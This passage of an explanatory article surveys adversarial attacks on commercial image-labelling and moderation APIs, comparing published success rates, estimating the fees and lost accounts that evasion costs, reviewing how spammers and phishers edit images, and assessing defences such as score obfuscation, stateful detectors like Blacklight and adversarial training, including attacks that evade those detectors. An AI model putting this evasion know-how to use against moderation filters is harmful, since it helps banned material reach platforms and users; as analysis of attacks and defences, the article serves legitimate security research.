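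Google's model may be easier to fool than ResNet-50, but the difference could also come from how success was counted. Liu and colleagues generally count an attack as successful when the returned label differs from the correct one. They do not explain in their experimental settings how they applied this rule to services that use their own sets of labels. If the top label for a photograph of a dog changed from "dog" to "snout", the attack would count as a success under a rule based on the top label, but not under Mao and colleagues' rule if "dog" still passed the threshold. A success rate of 100% could therefore mean that the service no longer recognised any of the objects, or only that its top label was easy to change.

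The sample size is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues give 200 images as their general setting, so each image would account for half a percentage point. Many of their laboratory rates end in .5, but every rate for the commercial services is a whole number. They may have rounded these rates or used fewer images, perhaps because of the query fees, which they give as their reason for testing only one rival. With 100 images, Tencent's 75% would be compatible with a true rate of about 66% to 83%.

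On Google, Baidu and Tencent, ADBA's successful attacks averaged fewer than 30 queries, but it failed on 35% to 67% of the photographs. In the laboratory, it eventually fooled ResNet-50 on every photograph, though some took far more queries. A low query budget could therefore explain many of its failures on the services, and the gap between the two attacks might narrow if both could make more queries.

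### Why 23% and 100% are not rival estimates

Both teams attacked Google Cloud Vision, where one reports an average of 23.2% and the other 100%. These figures come from very different experiments.

| | Mao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the service | None before the final picture | The label for each query |
| Perturbation limit | 0.1 | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Pictures | 200 from ten categories | Random ImageNet photographs, 200 in the general setting |
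| Success | No accepted label above the threshold | Returned label differs from the correct one |
| What the rate describes | An average over good and bad methods | One method, adjusted to each picture |

Mao and colleagues allowed larger changes to each pixel, which should have made their attacks easier, but their attackers were at a disadvantage because they had no feedback. Their average also includes methods that no informed attacker would choose for transfer. The Google models were almost certainly different too, because the publications were years apart.

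These results therefore don't establish that Google became four times easier to fool, or that queries quadruple an attacker's chances. A fair comparison would require running both attacks on the same photographs in the same week, judging them by the same rule, and sending the unaltered photographs as a control.

### Noise and simple filters

Early studies of commercial services often allowed larger changes to the images than recent studies do. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust to Noise* (2017), Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran showed that random noise could change Google's labels for pictures that people could still recognise. They didn't need a surrogate model or a gradient estimate.

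In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to moderation services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba. They tested detectors for violence, pornography and pictures of politicians, and counted an attack as successful when the top label was no longer correct. A moderation service can combine a classifier with tools that find and outline objects, and sometimes with human review.

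Their simplest attacks added noise, changed the brightness, or converted the picture to greyscale or pure black and white. They report that these image-processing attacks succeeded 100% of the time on every detector listed. The changes could be obvious, and several would exceed the small perturbation limits used elsewhere in the literature. That might not bother someone trying to publish a banned picture, who needs viewers to recognise the subject but may not care whether they notice the editing.

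Li and colleagues also developed attacks that use a segmentation network to find the important part of an image, the pixels showing a person or face, and then search for changes there. They report a success rate of over 90% in their summary, but the detailed results vary much more. Three versions of the attack succeeded 88%, 100% and 91% of the time on Baidu's violence detector, but only 12%, 19% and 36% of the time on Alibaba's pornography detector.

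These attacks took a few thousand queries, while some earlier methods needed hundreds of thousands. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the providers, so the results are best read as a record of what worked in 2019. The results also show why a success rate should be reported with a description of how the altered pictures looked.

### Are general-purpose models any safer?

General-purpose models that accept pictures and answer in words are replacing some image services. These models don't choose from a fixed list, so measuring an attack's success is even harder. An attack might change a model's description from "a dog on a sofa" to "a brown animal indoors", which is vaguer but not wrong. Researchers can ask the model for a single category name, as *Grounding-Driven Attack* does, or have a person or another model compare the descriptions.

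Li, Zhao and colleagues took the second approach in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). They altered each picture so that a commercial model would describe it as if it were a different picture they had chosen, and used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of the two pictures were similar enough. With a transfer attack and a limit of 16/255, they reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

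That is a striking result for a targeted attack, but the rate depends on how much similarity the judge requires, and two similar descriptions can name different objects. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker can obtain any chosen label 90% of the time. The commercial models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their successors may behave differently.

The weakness would plausibly carry over to language models that rely on an image network. If an attack changes the image network's output so that a cat looks like a dog, the language model may reason correctly about the wrong animal, and better language ability alone would not correct the error.

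Tests on open models show a similar weakness. Besides the CLIP model mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues attacked models that locate objects in an image instead of labelling the whole image. DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of images against an object detector within 50 queries and on 69.5% within 1,000. Against a model that outlines objects, the rates were 33.5% and 64.0%. An attack on the detector succeeded if it reduced a standard accuracy score below 0.2, and an attack on the outlining model succeeded if the predicted outline overlapped the correct one by less than half. Neither criterion measures how often a moderation customer's system would miss the object that mattered.

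### Why results expire

A provider can replace the model behind an API without changing the interface, and an adversarial example may then stop working. That may be why the NES team's picture no longer fooled Google Cloud Vision two years later. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that Rekognition continues to learn from new data.

The three-pixel classifier shows how this happens. The altered image (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) fools the original model, whose sum is 2a − b + 0.5c. Suppose the provider retrains the model and the new sum is

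2a − b − 0.5c + 0.5.

The starting image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) still has a sum of 0.75 and the label "yes", so an ordinary customer would notice no difference. But the old adversarial example now has a sum of 0.125 and is labelled "yes" again, so it would no longer work for an attacker who had saved it.

Retraining removed one adversarial example but created another, so the new model is just as easy to fool. The sign for pixel c has changed, so the attacker now raises that pixel instead of lowering it. The resulting image, (0.25, 0.75, 0.75), stays within the same limit of 0.25, and its sum is −0.125, which gives the label "no".

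After the service updates its model, an attacker who can query it will usually have to search again for pictures that fool it, but can use the same method. An attacker who relies on transfer may not have to recompute anything, because the surrogate hasn't changed. Some old pictures will still work, depending on how the model's decision boundary has changed.

Published success rates can become too high or too low when a provider updates its model. Retraining on more varied pictures may make a service more robust, but a new model may also share more weaknesses with public networks, especially if the provider builds it on one of them. Attacks have changed the labels returned by Google's service in published tests from 2017 to 2026, which suggests that ordinary updates have not removed the underlying problem. A customer who wants to know how vulnerable the current model is would have to test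 it again after each update.

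## What does evasion cost, and do real attackers use these methods?

The fees for fooling a commercial image service are small. In 2019, Juuti and colleagues estimated that one targeted adversarial example against Google Cloud Vision cost about $0.60 with PRISM, their surrogate-guided attack, and about $26 with the older NES attack. The table shows both fees recalculated at Google Cloud's list price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, and includes DPAttack, the label-only attack that averaged about 20 queries per photograph on the same service.

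| Attack | Goal | Queries per picture | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Chosen label | about 20,000 | $30.00 |
| PRISM | Chosen label | about 500 | $0.75 |
| DPAttack | Any wrong label | about 20 | $0.03 |

The first two fees are slightly higher than the 2019 estimates, probably because Juuti and colleagues based their prices on lower query counts. At $1.50 per 1,000, $0.60 buys 400 queries, close to the 390 that their published example took, and $26 buys about 17,300, close to the 17,000 that 170 steps of 100 queries would need.

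DPAttack accepted any wrong label, so its three-cent fee doesn't show that targeted attacks have become 25 times cheaper since 2019. GuidedRay, a label-only attack from 2026, is a better guide to their current cost. It succeeded in 40.2% of targeted attacks on a laboratory network within 5,000 queries, though its perturbation limit of 0.2 made the task easier than the Cloud Vision attacks' limit of 0.1 would have. At Google's price, each attempt would cost at most $7.50, and each success at most about $19 on average.

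A few difficult pictures can make up most of the cost. At the same price, Juuti and colleagues' agile attacker would have paid about 16 cents for each of the 74 easier tasks it solved on Inception-v3, and about $95 for each of the 20 hardest.

Google Cloud's free allowance would let an attacker using DPAttack alter about 50 photographs a month. But published success rates may be too optimistic. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks work less well on cloud services than research papers suggest, and attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers measure them. Even if DPAttack failed nine times out of ten and the attacker gave up after 20 queries each time, though, a success would cost only 30 cents.

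### When a query can cost an account

Social networks usually charge no fee per uploaded picture, but they may suspend an account that posts banned material. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) therefore argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the total number of queries is an incomplete measure of cost. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a prohibited category, whatever the picture shows. A photograph of a puppy mistaken for pornography is flagged, while a successful adversarial example is not.

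The cost of an attack is then

cost = Nₒ · cₒ + N_f · c_f,

where Nₒ and N_f are the numbers of ordinary and flagged queries, and cₒ and c_f are their prices. Debenedetti and colleagues write this slightly differently, with a basic price for every query and an extra penalty for flagged ones.

Suppose an ordinary query costs $0.0015 and a platform suspends an account after ten flagged queries. If a replacement account costs $1, each flagged query costs about $0.10. The table compares two invented attacks at these prices.

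| | Ordinary queries | Flagged queries | Total queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | 200 | 300 | $20.15 |
| Attack B | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | $6.43 |

Attack A uses less than a third as many queries but costs more than three times as much. It would be cheaper only if a flagged query cost less than about 5.7 times as much as an ordinary one.

Label-only attacks tend to resemble Attack A, because they keep testing images close to the original, many of which still get the original label. Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries in attacks on ResNet-50. ImageNet has no banned categories, so they treated each photograph's own label as banned. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a typical change of 8/255 (about 0.03) in L∞ distance, or 10 in L2 distance.

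| Attack | Distance | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |

If a platform suspended an account after every ten flagged queries, even RayS would use up 24 accounts on a single picture.

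Debenedetti and colleagues then built versions of these attacks that reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while ordinary queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. Applying the less favourable end of each range to the figures above gives 116 flagged and 286 ordinary queries, so the total would rise only from 328 to about 400. On a commercial detector of explicit images, the modified attack made 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original.

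The trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump under an L2 limit, where flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 while ordinary queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. The table implies 799 ordinary queries before the change, so even the smaller increase brings the total to about 280,000. These would cost about $420 at Google's price and avoid at most 424 flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this attack makes sense only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

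Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, point out that ordinary queries can also use up accounts. Their example is X, which lets an account post up to 2,400 times a day and suspends it after about five to ten violations. If X allows ten violations and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches either limit, a flagged post uses up as much of an account as 240 ordinary ones, well below the ratio of 1,000. An attack that sent a million ordinary posts and 100 flagged ones would lose ten accounts to suspension but need about 400 more because of the daily limit. The attacker could wait for the daily limit to reset instead of opening more accounts, but sending a million posts from one account at a time would take more than a year.

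Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that take both prices into account, and report total costs up to 40% lower than with earlier methods in some settings. That saving is useful, but a 40% reduction would still leave about 14 of the 24 accounts.

Assigning the same penalty to every flagged query is a simplification. A platform may ignore the first nine violations and close the account after the tenth. The penalty also depends on where the attacker sends the images. A company that sells moderation expects its customers to send banned images, so a flagged answer from its API may have no consequences.

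### Time and skill

An attacker also has to spend time choosing a method, making it work and checking the results. An hour of work at $30 costs as much as 20,000 queries at $1.50 per 1,000.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured the human effort involved.

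A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors showed why that effort matters. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last. The third-placed team needed 608 queries and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's method if it let them start earning money sooner.

Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. But someone has to build such a tool only once, so the cost per picture falls as more people use it.

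### What attackers have done

The most direct evidence about images comes from spam. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about four million images from popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban pornography. They looked for explicit pictures that carried an advertisement, such as a web address or QR code, and had got past at least one of four detectors. The detectors were commercial products from Google, Baidu and Clarifai and an open model from Yahoo. They found 4,353 such images, which had been edited in the following ways.

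| Edit | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Colour changes | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlays | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because spammers often combined edits. People could easily see the changes, yet 35.6% of the images got past all four detectors. The collection included only images that had fooled at least one detector, so this figure doesn't measure the share of all pornography that the detectors missed.

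Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures that had fooled every detector with changes almost too faint to see, and found none. To test this search, they made 200 adversarial examples using a white-box attack on Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model missed all 200, but the researchers' own tool caught 196. They concluded that the spammers probably relied on a fixed set of edits and did not compute gradients.

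This evidence is good but limited. The test examples were tailored to Yahoo's model, so the tool might have missed examples tailored to another detector. The collection also shows the habits of only a limited number of spammers in 2018. The three largest campaigns produced 56% of the images, and 1,238 of the 1,325 images in the largest campaign were variants of a single picture.

It also suggests that those spammers didn't mind losing accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the images. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts, almost one for each image. Spammers had hijacked some accounts from ordinary users, so a suspension may have cost them less than it would someone who had to buy each account.

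Phishers also prefer simple tricks. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its deep-learning detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 of these pages, mentions blurred logos and added background patterns.

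More recent pages use even simpler methods. *TraceScope* (2026) describes phishing pages that show a generic security message and no logo. Detectors that look for logos caught about 0% to 12% of them. These detectors have nothing to compare when the logo is missing, so the criminal doesn't need to compute a perturbation.

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. Their search doesn't cover incidents in 2025 or 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intruders, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no independent evidence.

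Surveys of practitioners provide less clear evidence. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning and found that evasion and poisoning did occur in practice, but less commonly than ordinary security incidents. Such answers don't establish whether an attacker computed a perturbation or just blurred a picture. Only 28.7% of the participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning, and they tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures.

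In earlier interviews with 28 organisations, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect attacks on their models, so the absence of reported attacks is weak evidence that none took place. The paper also states that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced "some degree of adversarial attacks", which could include demonstrations by researchers.

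### How realistic is the usual attacker?

In most laboratory studies, the attacker must disguise a particular image, can change it only slightly, and sees the model's answer to every query. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) argues that it is unclear how this threat model applies to deployed vision systems. The spammers on Baidu Tieba, for example, could choose any explicit picture and edit it visibly.

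They may also have received less information than the laboratory attacker. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam filter had four layers, some of which didn't use machine learning. Its decision depended on several of them and wasn't immediate. A spammer whose post disappeared an hour later couldn't tell whether the picture, the account or the speed of posting was the cause, which made it hard to search for a decision boundary.

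This criticism applies less to image prediction APIs. An outsider normally can't query a company's network-intrusion detector, but anyone with a payment card can send pictures to an image API and get immediate answers. The assumption about queries is therefore realistic for an attacker who uses the API directly. The requirement that the perturbation be tiny is harder to justify, because whether it needs to be tiny depends on who will look at the picture afterwards.

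### Are crude edits enough?

An attacker who doesn't have to hide the editing may need very few attempts. If a crude edit got past a filter one time in three, a spammer would need three uploads on average, two of them flagged. In the laboratory, RayS needed 244 flagged queries for one picture. Even an edit that worked only one time in 50 would take far fewer flagged uploads than that.

Visible edits may also alert the people the attacker wants to deceive. Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested this with 470 participants, who had to tell real web pages from phishing pages. Participants recognised phishing pages that had got past the commercial detector more often than unaltered phishing pages. An attacker may therefore get a page past the detector but deceive fewer of the people who see it.

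Three of the four kinds of edit that the researchers made themselves deceived people about as well as unaltered phishing pages did. Participants recognised a phishing page more often when it had added spelling mistakes, but they tended to overlook a new background image, even though it changed far more of the page. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

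Crude edits are also a poor way to get a chosen label. Blurring a photograph of a harmless mole might make a classifier less certain, but there is no reason to expect the classifier to return "malignant". An impostor who needs a face to match one particular person has the same problem, and an obviously altered photograph could lead someone to check it by hand. A faint, computed perturbation can target a particular label and is harder to notice.

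### Could successful attacks go unnoticed?

Adversarial examples are meant to look normal, and a filter that accepts one raises no alarm. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling proof that attackers don't use gradients a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for a nearly impossible proof.

The way researchers collect examples can also hide successful attacks. The detector had classified all 9,000 phishing pages with low confidence, so the sample would have excluded any page it accepted with high confidence. Attacks that search for the smallest change usually end near the decision boundary, so some might have appeared in the sample. A transfer attack has to push an image further past the boundary, so the sample would be more likely to miss it.

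Attackers can also search systematically without gradients, as Square Attack and RayS show. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the possibility that a malware attacker might do the same by trying random changes and keeping the best. At the 2022 seminar that prompted Apruzzese and colleagues' work, people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". An attacker who guesses and builds on the guesses that work is carrying out a slow black-box attack by hand.

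A finished picture reveals little about that process. Nearly half the spam images in the 2019 collection contained added noise, but a researcher looking at one can't tell whether the spammer used the first noise pattern they tried or tested 500. The search for faint changes addressed the narrower question of whether near-invisible perturbations were common in that kind of spam. Yuan, Tang and colleagues found none, which is fairly convincing evidence that they weren't, since the search would probably have found some if they had been.

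For spam and phishing, the better-supported explanation is that attackers don't need optimised perturbations because simple edits are enough. This explanation has much less support for medical claims and identity checks, where a visible edit would arouse suspicion and the attacker may need the model to output a particular label. None of these studies looked for attacks in those two areas, so successful ones could have gone unnoticed.

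### What data would settle the question?

A platform could have people review a random sample of the images it accepted, including those its model was confident about. This would avoid the bias of collecting only suspicious or uncertain cases. Reviewers could then check the banned images that the filter missed for faint perturbations, ideally by comparing them with the originals, which may be available because spammers often reuse pictures.

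The platform would also need to add known adversarial examples, as Yuan, Tang and colleagues did, to measure how many the reviewers overlook. Suppose reviewers caught 98% of the planted examples but found no real ones among 10,000 independently chosen images that the filter had missed. The true share of adversarial examples among the images the filter misses would then probably be below about 0.03%. If reviewers found dozens of real ones, the view that attackers have no use for such methods would be hard to defend.

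Query records could show whether attackers search systematically, even when their edits are visible. A long series of nearly identical pictures that ends when one gets through would suggest that the sender was learning from the answers. A few unrelated edits copied across many accounts would suggest a fixed set of tricks. The platform would have to link each person's accounts, since a spammer with 1,314 accounts could send each picture in a search from a different one.

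Attackers' software would be the most direct evidence of which methods they use. If police seized a tool that estimated gradients or searched for a decision boundary, they could identify the method from its code and might learn from its logs how often it had worked.

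## What can a provider do about it?

A score-based attack relies on confidence scores, and a long search relies on an account that can keep sending similar pictures. A provider can interfere with either, or train a model that is less likely to be fooled by small changes to a picture. Each of these defences has some drawback for honest customers.

### Changing the scores

The easiest defence is to withhold or round the scores. But withholding them no longer hinders an attacker much if any wrong label will do, and attacks that take large steps can still work with some rounding.

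Both measures also hurt customers such as the marketplace that uses scores to decide which pictures to reject and which to review. The marketplace could instead register its thresholds with the provider, which would return only "reject", "review" or "publish". The marketplace could still sort pictures by the same thresholds, and an attacker would see one of three answers instead of a finely graded score.

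A provider can also add a little random noise to each incoming picture. The scores then vary from query to query, so an attacker can't tell whether a small improvement is real. The noise sometimes also changes the label an honest customer receives.

A third approach leaves the label alone and reports misleading scores. Write L for the gap between the top score and the runner-up, which an untargeted attack tries to push below zero. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, a defence from 2022, divides the range of L into intervals of length τ. In its simplest version it reports a gap of

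2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ = 6, a true gap of 3 comes out as 3 and a true gap of 2 comes out as 4, so the attack seems to be failing whenever it makes progress. The weakness is that an attacker who suspects this can simply look for larger gaps instead of smaller ones.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tried to mislead a search in either direction. Their defence cuts each interval into narrow bands and alternates between two formulas. With their settings, a true gap L between 0 and 6 is reported as 1.8 + 0.7L in half the bands and 1.8 − 0.3L in the other half.

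Suppose an attack reduces the true gap from 3.0 to 2.8. These values fall in different kinds of band, so the reported gap drops from 3.9 to 0.96 and the attacker keeps the change. A further improvement to 2.6 raises the reported gap to 1.02, so the attacker rejects it. Every true gap between 2.8 and zero is reported as more than 0.96, so the search is stuck unless a single change flips the label.

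Fu and colleagues tested these defences with Square Attack, at ε = 0.05 and with 2,500 queries per image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended network classified correctly. The table shows how many a WideResNet-50 still got right under the standard attack and under the most damaging of four versions, three of which they had adapted to cope with defences.

| Defence | No attack | Standard attack | Most damaging version |
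|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Random noise, weaker | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Random noise, stronger | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers, simple version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers, later version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Dashed Line Defense held up best, with 60.9% of the photographs still correctly classified under the version of the attack that damaged it most. That version is slow because it sometimes accepts apparent setbacks, and it left 58.1% correctly classified even on the undefended network. The defence therefore seems to help mainly by forcing attackers to use a less efficient search, which might get further with more than 2,500 queries.

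Dashed Line Defense also makes the reported confidence less useful to customers. In a two-label classifier whose scores are logits, true score gaps of 3.0 and 2.8 correspond to confidences of 95% and 94%, but the defense would report 98% and 72%. With its threshold of 90%, the marketplace would automatically reject one picture of a weapon and send a nearly identical one to a reviewer.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks. Random noise does not stop all of these attacks either. Liu and colleagues found that DPAttack fooled a noise-protected network on every image with an average of 29 queries, although its changes to the images were larger than ε = 0.05 would allow.

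Altering the scores doesn't stop transfer attacks, because the attacker computes the change to the image on a surrogate model. In the three-pixel classifier, the image (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) has a sum of −0.125 whether the service reports the score, rounds it or hides it, so the label is still "no". Random noise may restore the correct label for an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary, but successful transfer attacks usually push images well past that boundary.

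### Remembering earlier pictures

Most query attacks send many versions of one picture, which few honest customers do. Stateful detection looks for this pattern in the query history, much as PRADA does for model extraction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts as a classifier, a feature extractor, a store of earlier queries and a similarity threshold. If a new picture is too similar to the stored ones, the service can reject the query or ban the account.

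Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used a neural network to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers. They trained it so that a picture and a slightly rotated or brightened copy would get similar lists. For each new picture x, the detector finds the customer's 50 most similar earlier pictures and computes

D(x) = (1/50) Σ ‖E(x) − E(xⱼ)‖₂,

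where E(x) is the list for x and the sum runs over those 50 pictures. If D(x) falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, sent in random order, would trigger one.

Targeted Boundary Attacks on CIFAR-10 took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Label-only NES attacks took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered one alarm every 51 queries. This detector can't raise alarms more often, because it needs 50 earlier pictures and clears its memory after each alarm. The attacks still succeeded every time, so the defence depends on each alarm setting the attacker back, for example because the provider closes the account.

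Chen and colleagues then attacked their own detector with methods designed to make the queries look less alike. The most effective succeeded on 76% of images and triggered an average of 97 alarms per success. At $1 per replacement account, the accounts would cost $97 and the queries about $20. They estimated that if the service kept a record of each customer's last 10,000 pictures, an attacker with a single account would need about 970,000 queries, costing roughly $1,500, to avoid every alarm.

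Storing 100 hours of a customer's history would cost the provider at most 14 cents a month at 2019 prices, even if the customer sent 1,800 pictures a minute without stopping.

*Blacklight* (2020) criticises this detector for being hard to train on anything but small pictures, and for catching only a small share of an attack's queries because it resets after each alarm. Blacklight uses fingerprints instead of a neural network. It coarsely rounds each picture's pixel values, divides them into short runs, and computes a hash for each run, which is a short code that is always the same for the same values. It keeps some of these codes and compares them with those of earlier pictures from all customers. Two versions of one picture usually share many codes, while unrelated pictures share few.

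Blacklight works very well against attacks that are not designed to evade it. According to the 2023 paper on trade-offs, it reduced the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. When Liu and colleagues tested it with a budget of 100 queries, it detected RayS, ADBA and HopSkipJump every time, after an average of five, two and nine queries respectively.

Attackers have since defeated Blacklight. Liu and colleagues modified DPAttack, which Blacklight had detected 76.5% of the time, and the detection rate fell to zero. The modified attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries. The original had succeeded on 48% against the same type of network without Blacklight, so evading the detector lowered the success rate by only five percentage points, assuming both tests used the same perturbation limit. OARS, an attack Feng and colleagues published in 2023, had already evaded several similarity-based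 detectors.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, also evaded Blacklight and proposed a two-stage detector. The first stage looks for similar pictures using a randomised comparison whose random values the provider keeps secret. The second checks how the confidence scores change over time. Scores for frames from a security camera may vary a little, but one frame's score doesn't affect what the next frame shows. An attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores. The provider can look for this pattern even if it returns only labels, because it still has the scores.

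In tests by Lee and colleagues, the two-stage detector caught every attack that used Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA or Square Attack, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%. The comparable figures for existing detectors were 97% for detection and 42% for false alarms. Lee and colleagues report that their detector also withstood OARS. Given Blacklight's history, it seems wise for a provider to wait until other researchers have attacked the new detector before relying on it.

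### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very low false-alarm rate can overwhelm a large service. Suppose one million honest customers each send a sequence of queries every day, and a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the sequences. It flags 1,000 honest customers a day. If there are also ten attackers and the detector catches them all, attackers make up about 1% of the 1,010 flagged customers. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

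qd / [qd + (1 − q)f],

where q is the share of sequences that are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

At five minutes each, checking 1,010 alarms would take 84 hours, a full day's work for about ten reviewers. A false-alarm rate of 6% would flag 60,000 honest customers every day. The rate on a real service could be lower, since few customers send long runs of near-identical pictures. But it would have to fall to 0.001% for even half the alarms to be correct.

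The 0.1% false-alarm rate in Chen and colleagues' work applies to each query, so a customer who sends many queries would fare worse than this example suggests. Someone who sent 100,000 pictures as varied as the CIFAR-10 training set could expect about 100 false alarms.

Closing an account after one alarm would therefore be reckless. The provider could slow down a flagged account or withhold scores from it while someone investigates, which would inconvenience an honest customer much less.

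### Who is behind the queries?

A detector that examines each account separately misses an attack spread across many accounts. Blacklight's shared history avoids this problem but creates another, because thousands of honest people may upload slightly different copies of one popular picture, and the copies' fingerprints will match.

Some attacks end before an account's history is long enough to reveal them. DPAttack averaged about 20 queries per success on commercial services, so it would usually finish before Chen and colleagues' detector had the 50 earlier pictures it needs. Blacklight can raise an alarm sooner.

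The API provider may not know who is attacking. If a dishonest seller uploads pictures to a marketplace, the provider receives them through the marketplace's account, mixed with other sellers' pictures. Suspending that account would punish the marketplace, which is the victim of the attack. The marketplace knows which seller sent each picture, so it is better placed to look for near-identical uploads and decide what to do about them.

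An attacker who wants just one mistake, on any picture, is even harder to detect. Chen and colleagues point out that their CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker should need only about 13 unrelated, unaltered pictures to find an error.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training tries to make the model itself harder to fool. Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the cost low on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst altered version of each picture:

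minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the picture, J is the loss, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand that attack. Training repeats these two steps.

In the three-pixel classifier, the worst change at ε = 0.25 flips the label of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Suppose adversarial training produces a classifier that uses 2a − 0.5b instead. The sum for this image is still 0.75, but the absolute values of the weights now add up to 2.5 instead of 3.5. The worst change therefore lowers the sum only to 0.125, and the label stays "yes".

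The new classifier ignores pixel c, which sometimes matters. The original classifier labels the picture (0.1, 0.5, 0.8) "yes", while the new one labels it "no". If "yes" is right, the provider has gained robustness on another picture but now mislabels this one.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. Its ImageNet ranking uses AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly white-box attacks, at ε = 4/255 (about 0.016), according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). The table gives the ranges that *VanillaBench* (2026) reports for robust models under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures.

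| Data set | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 82–94% | 27–64% | 99.44% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50–84% | 26–64% | 93.58% |

The model with the highest accuracy on clean pictures may not be the one with the highest accuracy under attack. These ranges also leave out some strong results. For example, a CIFAR-10 network published in 2023 and trained with 50 million extra synthetic pictures reached 93.27% accuracy on clean pictures and 71.07% under attack.

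Part of the clean accuracy that robust models lose relative to ordinary ones may be due to architecture, but *VanillaBench* still found a substantial loss when it compared models with similar architectures. However, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a method that improves both clean and robust accuracy over earlier forms of adversarial training.

Black-box attackers do much worse against adversarially trained models. Liu and colleagues tried several label-only attacks on such models with a limit of 1,000 queries. The best succeeded on 22.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 50.5% of ImageNet images, compared with about 98% on undefended models for each data set. The ImageNet figure is for a perturbation limit of ε = 0.05. The CIFAR-10 figure probably is too, since they used that limit in most of their tests.

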